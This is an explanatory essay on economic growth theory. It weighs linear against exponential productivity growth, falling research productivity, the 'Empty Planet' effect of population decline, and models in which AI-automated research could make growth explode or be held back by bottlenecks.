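Many of these countries were catching up with the United States for much of the period. Percentage growth normally slows as a country approaches the leader, regardless of what happens at the technological frontier, so a slowdown in Taiwan is weak evidence about the limits of technology. In some places growth was slower than linear. The euro area gained 3.7% of the 1947 American level per year up to 1990 and 1.6% afterwards, and Japan's gains fell from 2.9% to 1.2%.

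The version the National Bureau of Economic Research issued later in 2026 makes a narrower claim. The February draft reported strong evidence of additive growth "across countries and time periods". In the later abstract, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive", and describe the international data as consistent with the linear model. The word "conditionally" allows for changes in the trend itself, which have happened before.

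### Straight lines that get steeper

Philippon divides the last four centuries into periods of linear growth because a single straight line cannot describe them all. Today's line, extended backwards, would reach zero TFP in the early 20th century. The data are British before 1914 and American from 1890, with each country's TFP set to 1 in 1890.

| Period | Country | Yearly gain | Gain as a share of TFP when the period began |
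|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | Britain | about 0 | about 0% |
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.8% |
| 1890–1933 | United States | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| Since 1933 | United States | 0.057 | 3.3% |

Jones and colleagues put the last yearly gain nearer to 0.07. The step from 0.0058 to 0.017 comes from switching from one country's data to another's, so only three breaks remain. Growth began around 1650, the yearly gain roughly quadrupled around 1830, and it rose three- to fourfold around 1930. Philippon links the last two breaks to general purpose technologies, which are inventions that many industries can use. The break around 1930 came as American industry was adopting electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale, decades after their invention.

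The American break is well established, but the British ones are inferred from income per person, because no direct TFP series goes back that far. Philippon converts income into TFP by assuming that hours of work per person and capital's share of income stayed constant, and calls these assumptions heroic. But Britons worked longer hours after 1770, and perhaps earlier, so some of the apparent TFP growth was extra labour. Growth was also so slow before 1914 that linear and exponential forecasts of British TFP were about equally accurate.

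Philippon proposes a model to explain the breaks. Growth is linear in most years, but each year there is a chance p that a new regime begins. When one does, the yearly gain becomes a fraction ξ of TFP at that moment. Philippon estimates p from the historical record at 0.5 to 1%, or one break every one or two centuries.

In this model, TFP grows linearly within each period, but its expected level grows exponentially in the long run because each new slope is proportional to the level already reached. The long-run growth rate λ satisfies λ² + pλ = p·ξ. If ξ is 1.5%, the average of the three breaks, λ is between 0.6% and 0.8% a year.

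The three breaks, like Hanson's growth modes, are too few to establish a trend of acceleration, although ξ rose each time, from 0.35% to 0.8% and then to 3.3%. The timing also fits poorly with acceleration. The gap between breaks shrank from about 180 years to about 100, and if it had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the next break would have come in the early 1990s. American productivity did pick up for a while then, but the linear model fits the data up to 2022 without a new slope.

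The productivity record therefore supports linear growth over decades and faster growth over centuries. Whether the present linear trend continues depends on whether a new general-purpose technology appears, which cannot be predicted from a fitted line.

AI is the obvious candidate to cause another break in the trend, and the breaks of 1830 and 1930 suggest how large it could be. A fourfold increase in the yearly gain today would raise American TFP growth from about 0.8% to about 3.3% a year. If the yearly gain then stayed constant, the growth rate would halve over the next thirty years as TFP doubled. Living standards would rise by a historic amount without a singularity.

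Such a break might also go unnoticed for some time. Philippon estimates that a forecaster using the data available in 1830 would not have recognised that year's break until around 1850. The American series in the 2026 study ends in 2022, so it provides no evidence on the effect of more recent AI systems.

AI might change more than the slope, because it could strengthen the effect of each discovery on later ones. In Philippon's example, a better microscope helps researchers find new molecules, which improve health, and the chain ends there. For growth to be exponential, the molecules would also have to help researchers build better microscopes, and so on without end. Philippon thinks this is hard to imagine outside computer manufacturing, and "all but impossible" in services "short of a true AI revolution".

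The size of this feedback makes a large difference over time. Suppose the American boom of the 1930s had happened twenty years earlier. If growth is exponential, TFP would now be 58% higher and output per hour about twice as high. If growth is linear, TFP would be about 10% higher and output per hour about 15% higher. Philippon finds the exponential answer implausible, which seems right for electricity, but a technology that does research might behave differently.

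Past automation gives some reason to expect a large effect from AI. In preliminary estimates, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that most American TFP growth came from better machines. The productivity of capital grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and all general improvements combined. Automation raised growth by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. AI could extend this to more tasks, although the tasks that remain unautomated may then limit overall growth.

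### The research behind each gain

The straight line in American TFP did not come from a constant amount of research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress with the effort that went into it, using the identity

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers in the whole economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of highly educated men. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, allowing for differences in pay. By this measure, American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the growth rate of TFP fell by a little less than half. Research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41.

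The fall might have been an illusion caused by researchers spreading out over more and more products. To check, Bloom and colleagues examined narrow fields where they could measure both effort and results.

| Field | Measure of progress | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Percentage growth of TFP | 5.1% |
| Computer chips | Percentage growth in transistors per chip | 6.8% |
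| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Percentage growth in yields | about 5% |
| Cancer and heart disease | Years of life saved | about 5% |

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the companies in the study, by an average of about 10% a year. The company data are less precise than the case studies but cover more of the economy.

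Guzey and colleagues object that these results depend on what counts as one idea. For chips, Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count fixed amounts because life expectancy has risen linearly, but they count percentages for crop yields, which have also risen linearly. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on the working paper, also asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

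In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, Bloom and his co-authors agree that ideas have no natural unit. They claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, and argue that their claim is only stronger if even linear growth requires ever more researchers.

The objection counts against the paper's title and against comparing the fields with one another, but it matters much less for the whole economy. If TFP has risen linearly since the 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, the gain per researcher has fallen to about one twenty-third, even in absolute terms. A constant number of researchers would probably have produced slower than linear growth, with a β above 1. The past linear trend therefore cannot simply be extended into a future in which the number of researchers stops rising.

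Guzey and colleagues also doubt the 18-fold figure for chips. Leaving out the companies' research on other products reduces it to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues themselves report. Guzey and colleagues show that further assumptions, such as a loss of talented engineers to software companies, could remove the increase, but they consider it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant.

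### Citations and patents

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, 2023) uses citations to test whether discoveries themselves have become less disruptive, across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it without citing the works it built on, which suggests that it replaced them, and −1 if later papers always cite both. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by more than 90%.

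Holst and colleagues (2024) traced most of this fall to gaps in the data. When all of a paper's references are missing from a database, later papers cannot be counted as citing them, so the paper scores 1 if it is cited at all. Such records are much more common for older papers, and removing them largely eliminated the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains without these records. Other critics note that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the index because later papers become more likely to cite both a work and its sources. The index is too sensitive to citation habits and record-keeping to add much to the evidence from productivity.

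Patents also show a different trend from TFP. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending have risen. Firms that increase their patenting still raise their productivity about as much as before, but the part of firms' growth that patenting does not account for has declined.

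The steady link between patents and productivity makes it harder to blame the slowdown on a shortage of ideas, although patents don't all represent the same amount of knowledge and firms may now patent smaller advances. The cause of the slowdown affects how much growth to expect from AI. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding enough researchers, human or artificial, should bring back rapid growth. If Fort and colleagues are right, the main constraint may be elsewhere in the economy, and a large increase in research might raise productivity much less than the number of new ideas would suggest.

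## Growth theory with human researchers: how progress can fade

Productivity has kept rising only because research effort rose too, so future growth depends partly on how many researchers there will be. Economists who study this link start from the fact, emphasised by Paul Romer in 1990, that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Charles Jones (2022) gives an example in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. A million office workers need a million computers, but a spreadsheet program only has to be written once. Everyone's income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, so more researchers can make everybody richer.

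The idea production function describes how researchers add to that stock:

dA/dt = ν·N·A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, which economists estimate from TFP. N is the number of researchers, and ν converts their work into progress. β measures diminishing returns, as before. If N is constant, this is the general growth equation from the beginning, with r equal to νN. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

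g = ν·N / A^β

More researchers raise the growth rate, while past progress lowers it if β is positive.

### Growth that needs ever more researchers

The growth rate can stay constant only if N rises as fast as A^β. If N grows by n a year and A grows by g, then A^β grows by β·g. The two are equal when

g = n/β

If the number of researchers grows 1% a year and β is 3, long-run growth is 0.33% a year. When growth is above that rate, A^β grows faster than N, and growth slows until it falls to 0.33%. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces it, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the simple model takes as given.

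If a country doubles its number of researchers and then continues as before, growth speeds up for a while, but the long-run growth rate does not change. A ends up 26% higher than it would have been (2^(1/3) = 1.26).

Better education has similar limits. It makes each researcher more productive, but the human lifespan limits how long anyone can spend in school. For gains in education to replace growth in the number of researchers indefinitely, people whose parents have twice as much knowledge and skill would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

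Romer's original model assumed a β of 0, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured a fall in research productivity, which is evidence against this assumption. If β is positive, a constant number of researchers still makes progress indefinitely, but at a falling rate.

### Why American growth stayed near 2%

A long-run rate of 0.33% seems inconsistent with the growth of American income per person, which has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones attributes the difference to changes that raised growth for decades but cannot continue forever. The table gives a rough breakdown of growth since the 1950s.

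| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | The length of a life |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | Everyone works |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | Nothing is left to reallocate |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | Everyone does research |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Population stops growing |

Some of these limits are already close. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s had almost 14, but later generations seem to have slightly less. The share of the population in work rose from about 55% to 62%, mainly because more women took jobs. Once such changes end, only population growth's contribution of 0.3 percentage points remains.

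The breakdown is less certain than it looks in the table. Jones did not measure the last two rows separately. He attributed one percentage point of growth to new ideas, assumed values under which population growth accounts for a third of that point, and assigned the rest to the rising share of researchers. The figure for better use of talent comes from research on falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, but a study of manufacturing found that the allocation of resources there had worsened.

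Research employment provides more direct evidence of a slowdown. In the United States, it grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003, but by 2.1% from 2003 to 2018. Across the rich countries of the OECD, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Including China and Russia nearly removes the slowdown, though much Chinese research may have gone into catching up with existing technology.

The world could employ many more researchers. The OECD's figures imply fewer than 10 million full-time researchers worldwide, or one or two people in every thousand. Many talented people in China, India and elsewhere have never had the chance to do research, and in 2016 women were still less than 12% of American inventors. Jones calculates that tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise incomes by 44%, and increasing it sevenfold would raise them by 91%. If half of either gain arrived within a century, it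 would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth. Employing more researchers could postpone the slowdown for a long time, but their share of the population cannot rise forever.

### What happens if the population shrinks

The formula g = n/β does not apply when n is negative, because the stock of ideas does not shrink along with the population. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens instead. Suppose the number of researchers falls at a rate η, so that N = N₀·e^(−ηt). Moving every A to the left side of the idea production function gives

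A^(β−1)·dA = ν·N₀·e^(−ηt)·dt

Integrating both sides, and writing g₀ for the growth rate at the start, gives

A = A₀·[1 + (β·g₀/η)·(1 − e^(−ηt))]^(1/β)

As time passes, e^(−ηt) goes to zero and A approaches a ceiling:

A* = A₀·(1 + β·g₀/η)^(1/β)

If growth starts at 2%, the population declines by 1% a year and β is 3, the ceiling is the cube root of 7, or only 1.9 times today's level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

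The ceiling exists because the total amount of future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to what today's number of researchers would do in 100 years. The ceiling is therefore the level that a constant number of researchers would reach in year 100. The table compares this case with others that have the same initial growth rate and β.

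| Year | Researchers grow by 1% a year | Constant number | Researchers fall by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The three paths are fairly close for the first fifty years. Growth slows sharply in all of them, to between 0.4% and 0.7% by year 50, because a β of 3 makes progress much harder whatever happens to the population. Over several centuries, the number of researchers matters more, and only the path with a shrinking population has a ceiling.

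The height of the ceiling is quite uncertain. These are its values for a decline of 1% a year:

| β | Initial growth of 1% | Initial growth of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

American TFP growth is now closer to 1% than to 2%. Jones starts from 1% and puts the ceiling for income per person 60 to 90% above today's level. The 90% figure allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, which lowers the estimate of β to about 2. Jones also estimates that half of the rise would take 85 to 133 years, but these times correspond to a population decline of 0.5% a year. If the population declines by 1% a year, the same formula gives about 50 to 75 years.

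Jones's simple model leaves out capital such as machines and buildings. If firms install more capital as technology improves, as they do in Philippon's calculations, a 1.9-fold rise in TFP would increase output per hour about 2.5-fold. Living standards would improve greatly, but growth would still end.

A shrinking society might also lose knowledge. Jones cites Kremer's example of Tasmania, whose population had worse technology after several thousand years of isolation than at the start. Kremer thought such losses unimportant for the world overall, and modern ways of storing information make them less likely. But if knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards would fall instead of levelling off.

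In a version of the model where families choose how many children to have, a society that acts early enough can return to a growing population and rising incomes. If it waits too long, even the best policy leads to stagnation, because additional people are valuable partly for the ideas they contribute, and by then few new ideas are appearing.

### Will the world's population decline?

The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) report that two-thirds of people live in countries where the average is below 2. In the 115 richest countries, the average is 1.5. If a population needs 2.1 children per woman to replace itself and a generation lasts 30 years, a rate of 1.5 eventually produces a decline of about 1.1% a year. The 1% decline used above is therefore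 realistic for a world that comes to resemble today's rich countries.

Forecasters disagree about when world population will start to decline. The United Nations' 2024 projections have it peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (IISD, *Global Population to Peak This Century*). *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. *Terra Incognita* (Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) concludes that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, and its projection peaks at about 9 billion around 2056 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The projections differ partly because recent births in 37 countries were 9.3% below what the UN projected.

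The Empty Planet result requires the population to decline for centuries, which a peak alone does not establish. The best evidence that the decline might last that long is the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. This number is more reliable than the yearly fertility rate, which falls when women postpone births and recovers when they have them later. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2026) quotes Geruso and Spears's finding that this number has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries and has not returned to 2.1 in any of them.

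Government policy has not reversed the decline in fertility either. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable, which raised yearly births for a time but did not change how many children women eventually had. Dean Spears and co-authors, in an abstract for the American Economic Association's *Low Fertility* session, find no rebound in fertility at the highest levels of income, education, health or gender equality, although some demographers once hoped for one in the richest and most equal societies.

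A small recovery in fertility is likely where women have only postponed births. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect one, but not much more without a large change in society. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) also projects a modest average increase by 2038 for the 44 populations in its comparison that had fewer than 1.5 children per woman in 2023, but all 44 remain below 1.5. In the UN's projections, nine of them rise above that level.

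Another argument for recovery relies on selection. People from large families tend to have more children, so groups with high fertility should make up a growing share of humanity. Suppose 1% of the population belongs to a group that grows by 2% a year while everyone else declines by 1%. World population would start growing again after about 130 years. But this assumes that the group's birth rate stays the same and its children stay in the group. If just under half of each generation adopted the majority's way of life, the group would not grow at all. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that a return to growth is not guaranteed even if fertility runs in families.

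Persistent low fertility therefore seems more likely than a full recovery over the next few generations. The evidence beyond that is thin, because twenty-four countries are a small sample and the populations that would have to recover do not exist yet. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, find that the size at which world population eventually stabilised would depend on when fertility began to rise. If fertility never rose, the period with more than 2 billion people alive would last only about 400 years, and four-fifths of all human births would already have taken place.

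Not all economists expect falling birth rates to slow growth. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues compared countries between 1950 and 2020 and found that output per worker grew faster where birth rates were lower. According to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a country with one fewer birth per hundred people in 1950 had about 26% higher output per worker in 2020, and TFP also grew faster where birth rates were lower. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of young workers, which encourages firms to invent and adopt labour-saving technology.

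These findings are consistent with Jones's model, because a country with few births can use ideas from the whole world. For this reason, Jones warns against applying the model to single countries. Acemoglu and colleagues compare countries during a period when the global number of researchers was rising, so their results cannot show what would happen if researcher numbers fell everywhere. But the results suggest that a shrinking workforce would push research towards automation, which the simple model does not include.

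### Why estimates of β range from 1 to 3

The ceiling depends on β, and the productivity records seem to support two different values. Bloom and colleagues' data imply a β of about 3 for the whole economy, while linear TFP growth corresponds to a β of 1. Philippon accepts that linear growth does not necessarily explain falling research productivity.

The estimates differ because they account for research effort differently. A β of 1 describes the output series alone, over a period when the number of researchers was rising, while a β of 3 describes how quickly growth would have slowed if that number had stayed the same.

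A rough calculation connects the two. On Philippon's straight line, American TFP rose about 3.2-fold between the mid-1930s and the mid-2000s, so its percentage growth rate fell by the same factor. Research effort rose 23-fold over roughly the same period, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 3.2 × 23, or about 74. That is about 3.2 to the power 3.7, which means progress became harder with a β of 3.7. The 23-fold rise in effort is about 3.2 to the power 2.7, so additional researchers offset 2.7 of this, leaving the β of 1 seen in the output data. Bloom and colleagues find a smaller slowdown in growth, so their 41-fold fall in research productivity gives a β of about 3.2.

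The higher value is the right one for a future without more researchers, but it is an average over very different fields. Jones reports values from 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, so β for the whole economy could change as some fields become more important.

If linear growth continued, American TFP would take about 120 years to double from its 2027 level. With a β of 3.7, the same calculation implies that research effort would have to rise 6.5-fold in that time, or about 1.6% a year. If the population fell by 1% a year throughout, the share of people in research would have to rise more than twentyfold. For the whole world, that means going from roughly one person in 800 to one in 40. This is possible in principle, but only if the additional researchers are as productive as the present ones. Linear growth could therefore continue through a century of population decline,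 but it would be much harder to sustain.

These calculations all count only human researchers, but N in the idea production function can include anything that does research. A constant amount of machine research, continued forever, would remove the ceiling even if the human population vanished, though growth would keep slowing. If machine research grew by n a year, long-run growth would again be n/β. Jones names artificial intelligence as one way the Empty Planet prediction could fail, and in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) he considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

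## Growth theory with automated research: when growth explodes and when bottlenecks hold it back

A company that earns more can buy more computers and run more copies of an AI system. If those copies do research, higher output leads to more research, which raises output again. Human population growth once created a similar loop, but rising incomes no longer lead to larger families. With machine researchers, growth depends on whether the loop outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

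*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines an economy in which machines do all the work. Its output is Y = A·K, where K is the number of machines and A is technology. Doubling the machines doubles both output and the resources available for research. A rises in proportion to total past research raised to the power 1/β. The data of Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 3.1, so doubling total research raises A 1.25-fold. Output has then risen 2.5-fold, which is enough to more than double the machines again. Growth therefore accelerates even though ideas are getting much harder to find.

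Scarce land or energy would weaken the loop, because doubling the machines would then less than double output. If output is A·K^c, growth is explosive when c + 1/β exceeds 1. With a β of 3.1, c only has to be greater than 0.68.

Erdil and Besiroglu also find that growth could be very fast without new ideas, if the economy could build digital workers that each replace one person. They estimate that $15,000 of computing hardware performs as many operations a year as a human brain. At that price, an economy that saves at least 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. They call any growth above 30% explosive, but growth at a steady 30% is still exponential, though very fast. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out the robots needed for physical work.

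### How much automation the loop needs

Complete automation may be far off, but the loop can work without it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study an economy in which several kinds of research help one another. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. A simplified version of their condition is

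f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + 1.43·f_G/β_G + f_Y > 1

Here f is the share of each activity that AI performs. The activities are software research (S), hardware research (H), general research in the rest of the economy (G) and the production of goods and services (Y).

Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each chip and the efficiency of its software. If effective compute rises by 1%, software research receives f_S per cent more input, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S per cent more efficient. Hardware research improves chips in the same way. These two effects make up the technological loop.

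The other two terms make up the economic loop, in which extra output buys extra chips. General research raises TFP by f_G/β_G per cent, and output rises by 1.43 times that amount because firms install more capital as technology improves. AI also contributes directly to production, in proportion to its share f_Y.

All four effects increase effective compute. If they add up to more than 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the last and growth is explosive, while a total of exactly 1% gives exponential growth. The table uses Davidson and colleagues' values of β.

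| Activity | β | Effect of doubling all past research | Term if fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 2-fold improvement | 1.0 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 32-fold improvement | 5.0 |
| General research | 3.1 | 1.25-fold improvement | 0.46 |
| Production | – | – | 1.0 |

Davidson and colleagues report that automating 13% of every activity is enough for explosive growth, because the terms add up to about 7.5. Their thresholds are 17% for software and hardware research together and 20% for hardware research alone. Automating only software research brings the sum to 1, the boundary between exponential and explosive growth, only when AI does all of it.

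The thresholds apply only to work done by computers, whose performance improves with all this research. They look low compared with the automation that has already happened, but only about 3% of the income of American private business goes to computers, according to Jones and Tonetti.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified condition, the same assumptions give a total of 1.32. The six years do not include the time it will take to automate software research.

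The result depends heavily on hardware, because automating 5% of hardware research contributes 0.25 to a total that exceeds the threshold by 0.32. Chips may become harder to improve, and if β for hardware rose to 1, the total would fall to 1.12. If instead only β for software were higher, at 1.2 rather than 1, the total would be 1.16. Growth would still be explosive after either change alone, but both together would lower the total to 0.96, and growth would slow.

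### Weak links

The simplified condition assumes that enough machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. They showed that if machine work cannot make up for the shortage, the tasks that people still do can take up a growing share of costs and limit total output as automated tasks become cheap. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

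In their model, growth can therefore stay moderate even when machines do nearly everything. This helps explain why growth has been fairly steady during a century of automation. Growth could still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti build on this work and call the essential tasks "weak links". Leaving out the weight of each task, they write output as

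Y = [sum of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y_i is the amount of task i and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. At σ = 0.5, the formula says that 1/Y is the sum of all the 1/Y_i. This works like the time needed for a job with several steps. If one step takes a third of the time and becomes instantaneous, the whole job still takes two-thirds as long as before, so the speed rises by only 50%.

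In general, if tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 108 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 and estimate that infinite productivity in all cognitive work would then raise output by about 18%. If σ were 1, infinite productivity in any one task would make output infinite.

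This calculation holds the amount of every other task constant, so it leaves out any other work done by people whose cognitive tasks have been automated. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double. Output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%, which is a large gain but far from explosive growth.

The evidence that σ is below 1 is good. The number of transistors on a chip has grown 50 million-fold since the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. The exact value of σ is less certain. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that σ can be no higher than these estimates, which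 include the effect of firms automating more tasks.

### Growth paths that look the same for 75 years

In the long run, what matters most is whether people remain essential to any task. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases:

- If some tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year.
- If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes.
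- If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth may explode or settle at a finite rate, depending on the other parameters.

Jones and Tonetti simulate all three cases at two speeds. The slower version assumes that the trend in American private business since 1950 continues, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Another draft put this gap at 5 points or more. The faster version assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

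| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not this century | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slower version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. The three cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Economies heading for an explosion and those heading for near-stagnation both speed up slightly during that time, because machines are still taking over more tasks. Whether machines can do the last human tasks matters only once the economy gets close to them.

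If the slower version is right, growth of 2 to 3% until the end of the century would not rule out a later singularity, and a modest acceleration would not be evidence that one is coming. Forecasters would have to study the remaining tasks directly to find out whether machines could ever do them. Growth statistics would be more useful in the faster version, where the acceleration is already large by 2030.

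### What the disagreement depends on

Jones and Tonetti combine the strength of the feedback into a single number, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. If Φ is below 1, the third case settles at a growth rate of

Φ·n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. The computer version has a Φ of 2.06. The private business version has 0.95, just below the threshold. With population growth of 1% a year, its long-run growth rate is 19%, but the economy takes so long to approach it that income barely departs from trend for decades. With a constant population, the long-run rate is zero. The forecasts of population decline therefore still matter when machines do most of the research, unless Φ exceeds 1.

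Small changes in the inputs can move Φ across the threshold. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula:

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1−σ))/g

Here p is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity (0.5%), x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year (1.7%), and g is the growth of total output (3%). These values give about 0.98. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 gives 1.3, so continuing past trends would eventually produce an explosion. Halving x instead gives 0.57 and long-run growth of only about 1.3% a year.

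Neither input is well known. To estimate x, Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They call this measurement heroic. If the true rate of automation were half their estimate, the smallest gap between machine and human improvement consistent with the data would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

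The speed of automation matters because bottlenecks need not be permanent. Even if machines had unlimited productivity in every automated task, the remaining human tasks would limit output. Each halving of the share of tasks done by humans would raise that limit 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3 and 5.9-fold at σ = 0.61. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent a growth explosion if automation advances fast enough. The required speed is higher when σ is low.

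*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives several reasons why Jones and Tonetti may underestimate that speed. Their model has only one stock of ideas, which improves all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies would direct research towards a bottleneck that limits the whole economy, because it is the most profitable problem to solve. The model also has no separate loop for AI improving AI, and no digital workers whose number can grow independently of other machines. The essay concedes that suggesting such additions is much easier than modelling them.

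Physical work is the hardest part of the economy to judge. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Hardware research also needs factories and laboratory equipment. The six-year simulation requires only 5% automation outside software research, which could leave nearly all physical work to people. That 5% is enough if more machine work can replace human work without limit. If physical tasks are weak links, machines would have to take them over too, at a pace that depends on how fast robots and factories can be built.

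### The philosophical argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the singularity in 2010 with a more general argument about intelligence. He proposed that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could build a successor at least 10% more intelligent again. As support, he argued that Alan Turing's modest advantage in intelligence over an average person was enough to let Turing design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important.

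Thorstad (2024) replies with two convincing objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, one example from the start of computing cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement, because the easiest discoveries come first. Second, the example depends on confusing intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

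Nick Bostrom's argument, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses an equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI system with intelligence I improves itself, its effort is proportional to I. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I squared and becomes infinite in finite time. The evidence for falling recalcitrance is that computer capacity doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

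Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant, citing the 18-fold increase that Bloom and colleagues found. Bostrom's reading of history is therefore wrong, but growth is still explosive after the correction. Constant effort per doubling means a β of 0 in the growth equation, and growth is explosive for any β below 1 when the number of machine researchers rises in proportion to the technology they improve. Transistor counts rose so much that even an 18-fold increase in effort implies a β of only about 0.2.

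The same reply applies to Thorstad's more general point that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad rightly treats this as one reason for doubt, not as proof that an explosion is impossible, because whether growth slows depends on how much harder ideas get and how quickly the number of machine researchers rises.

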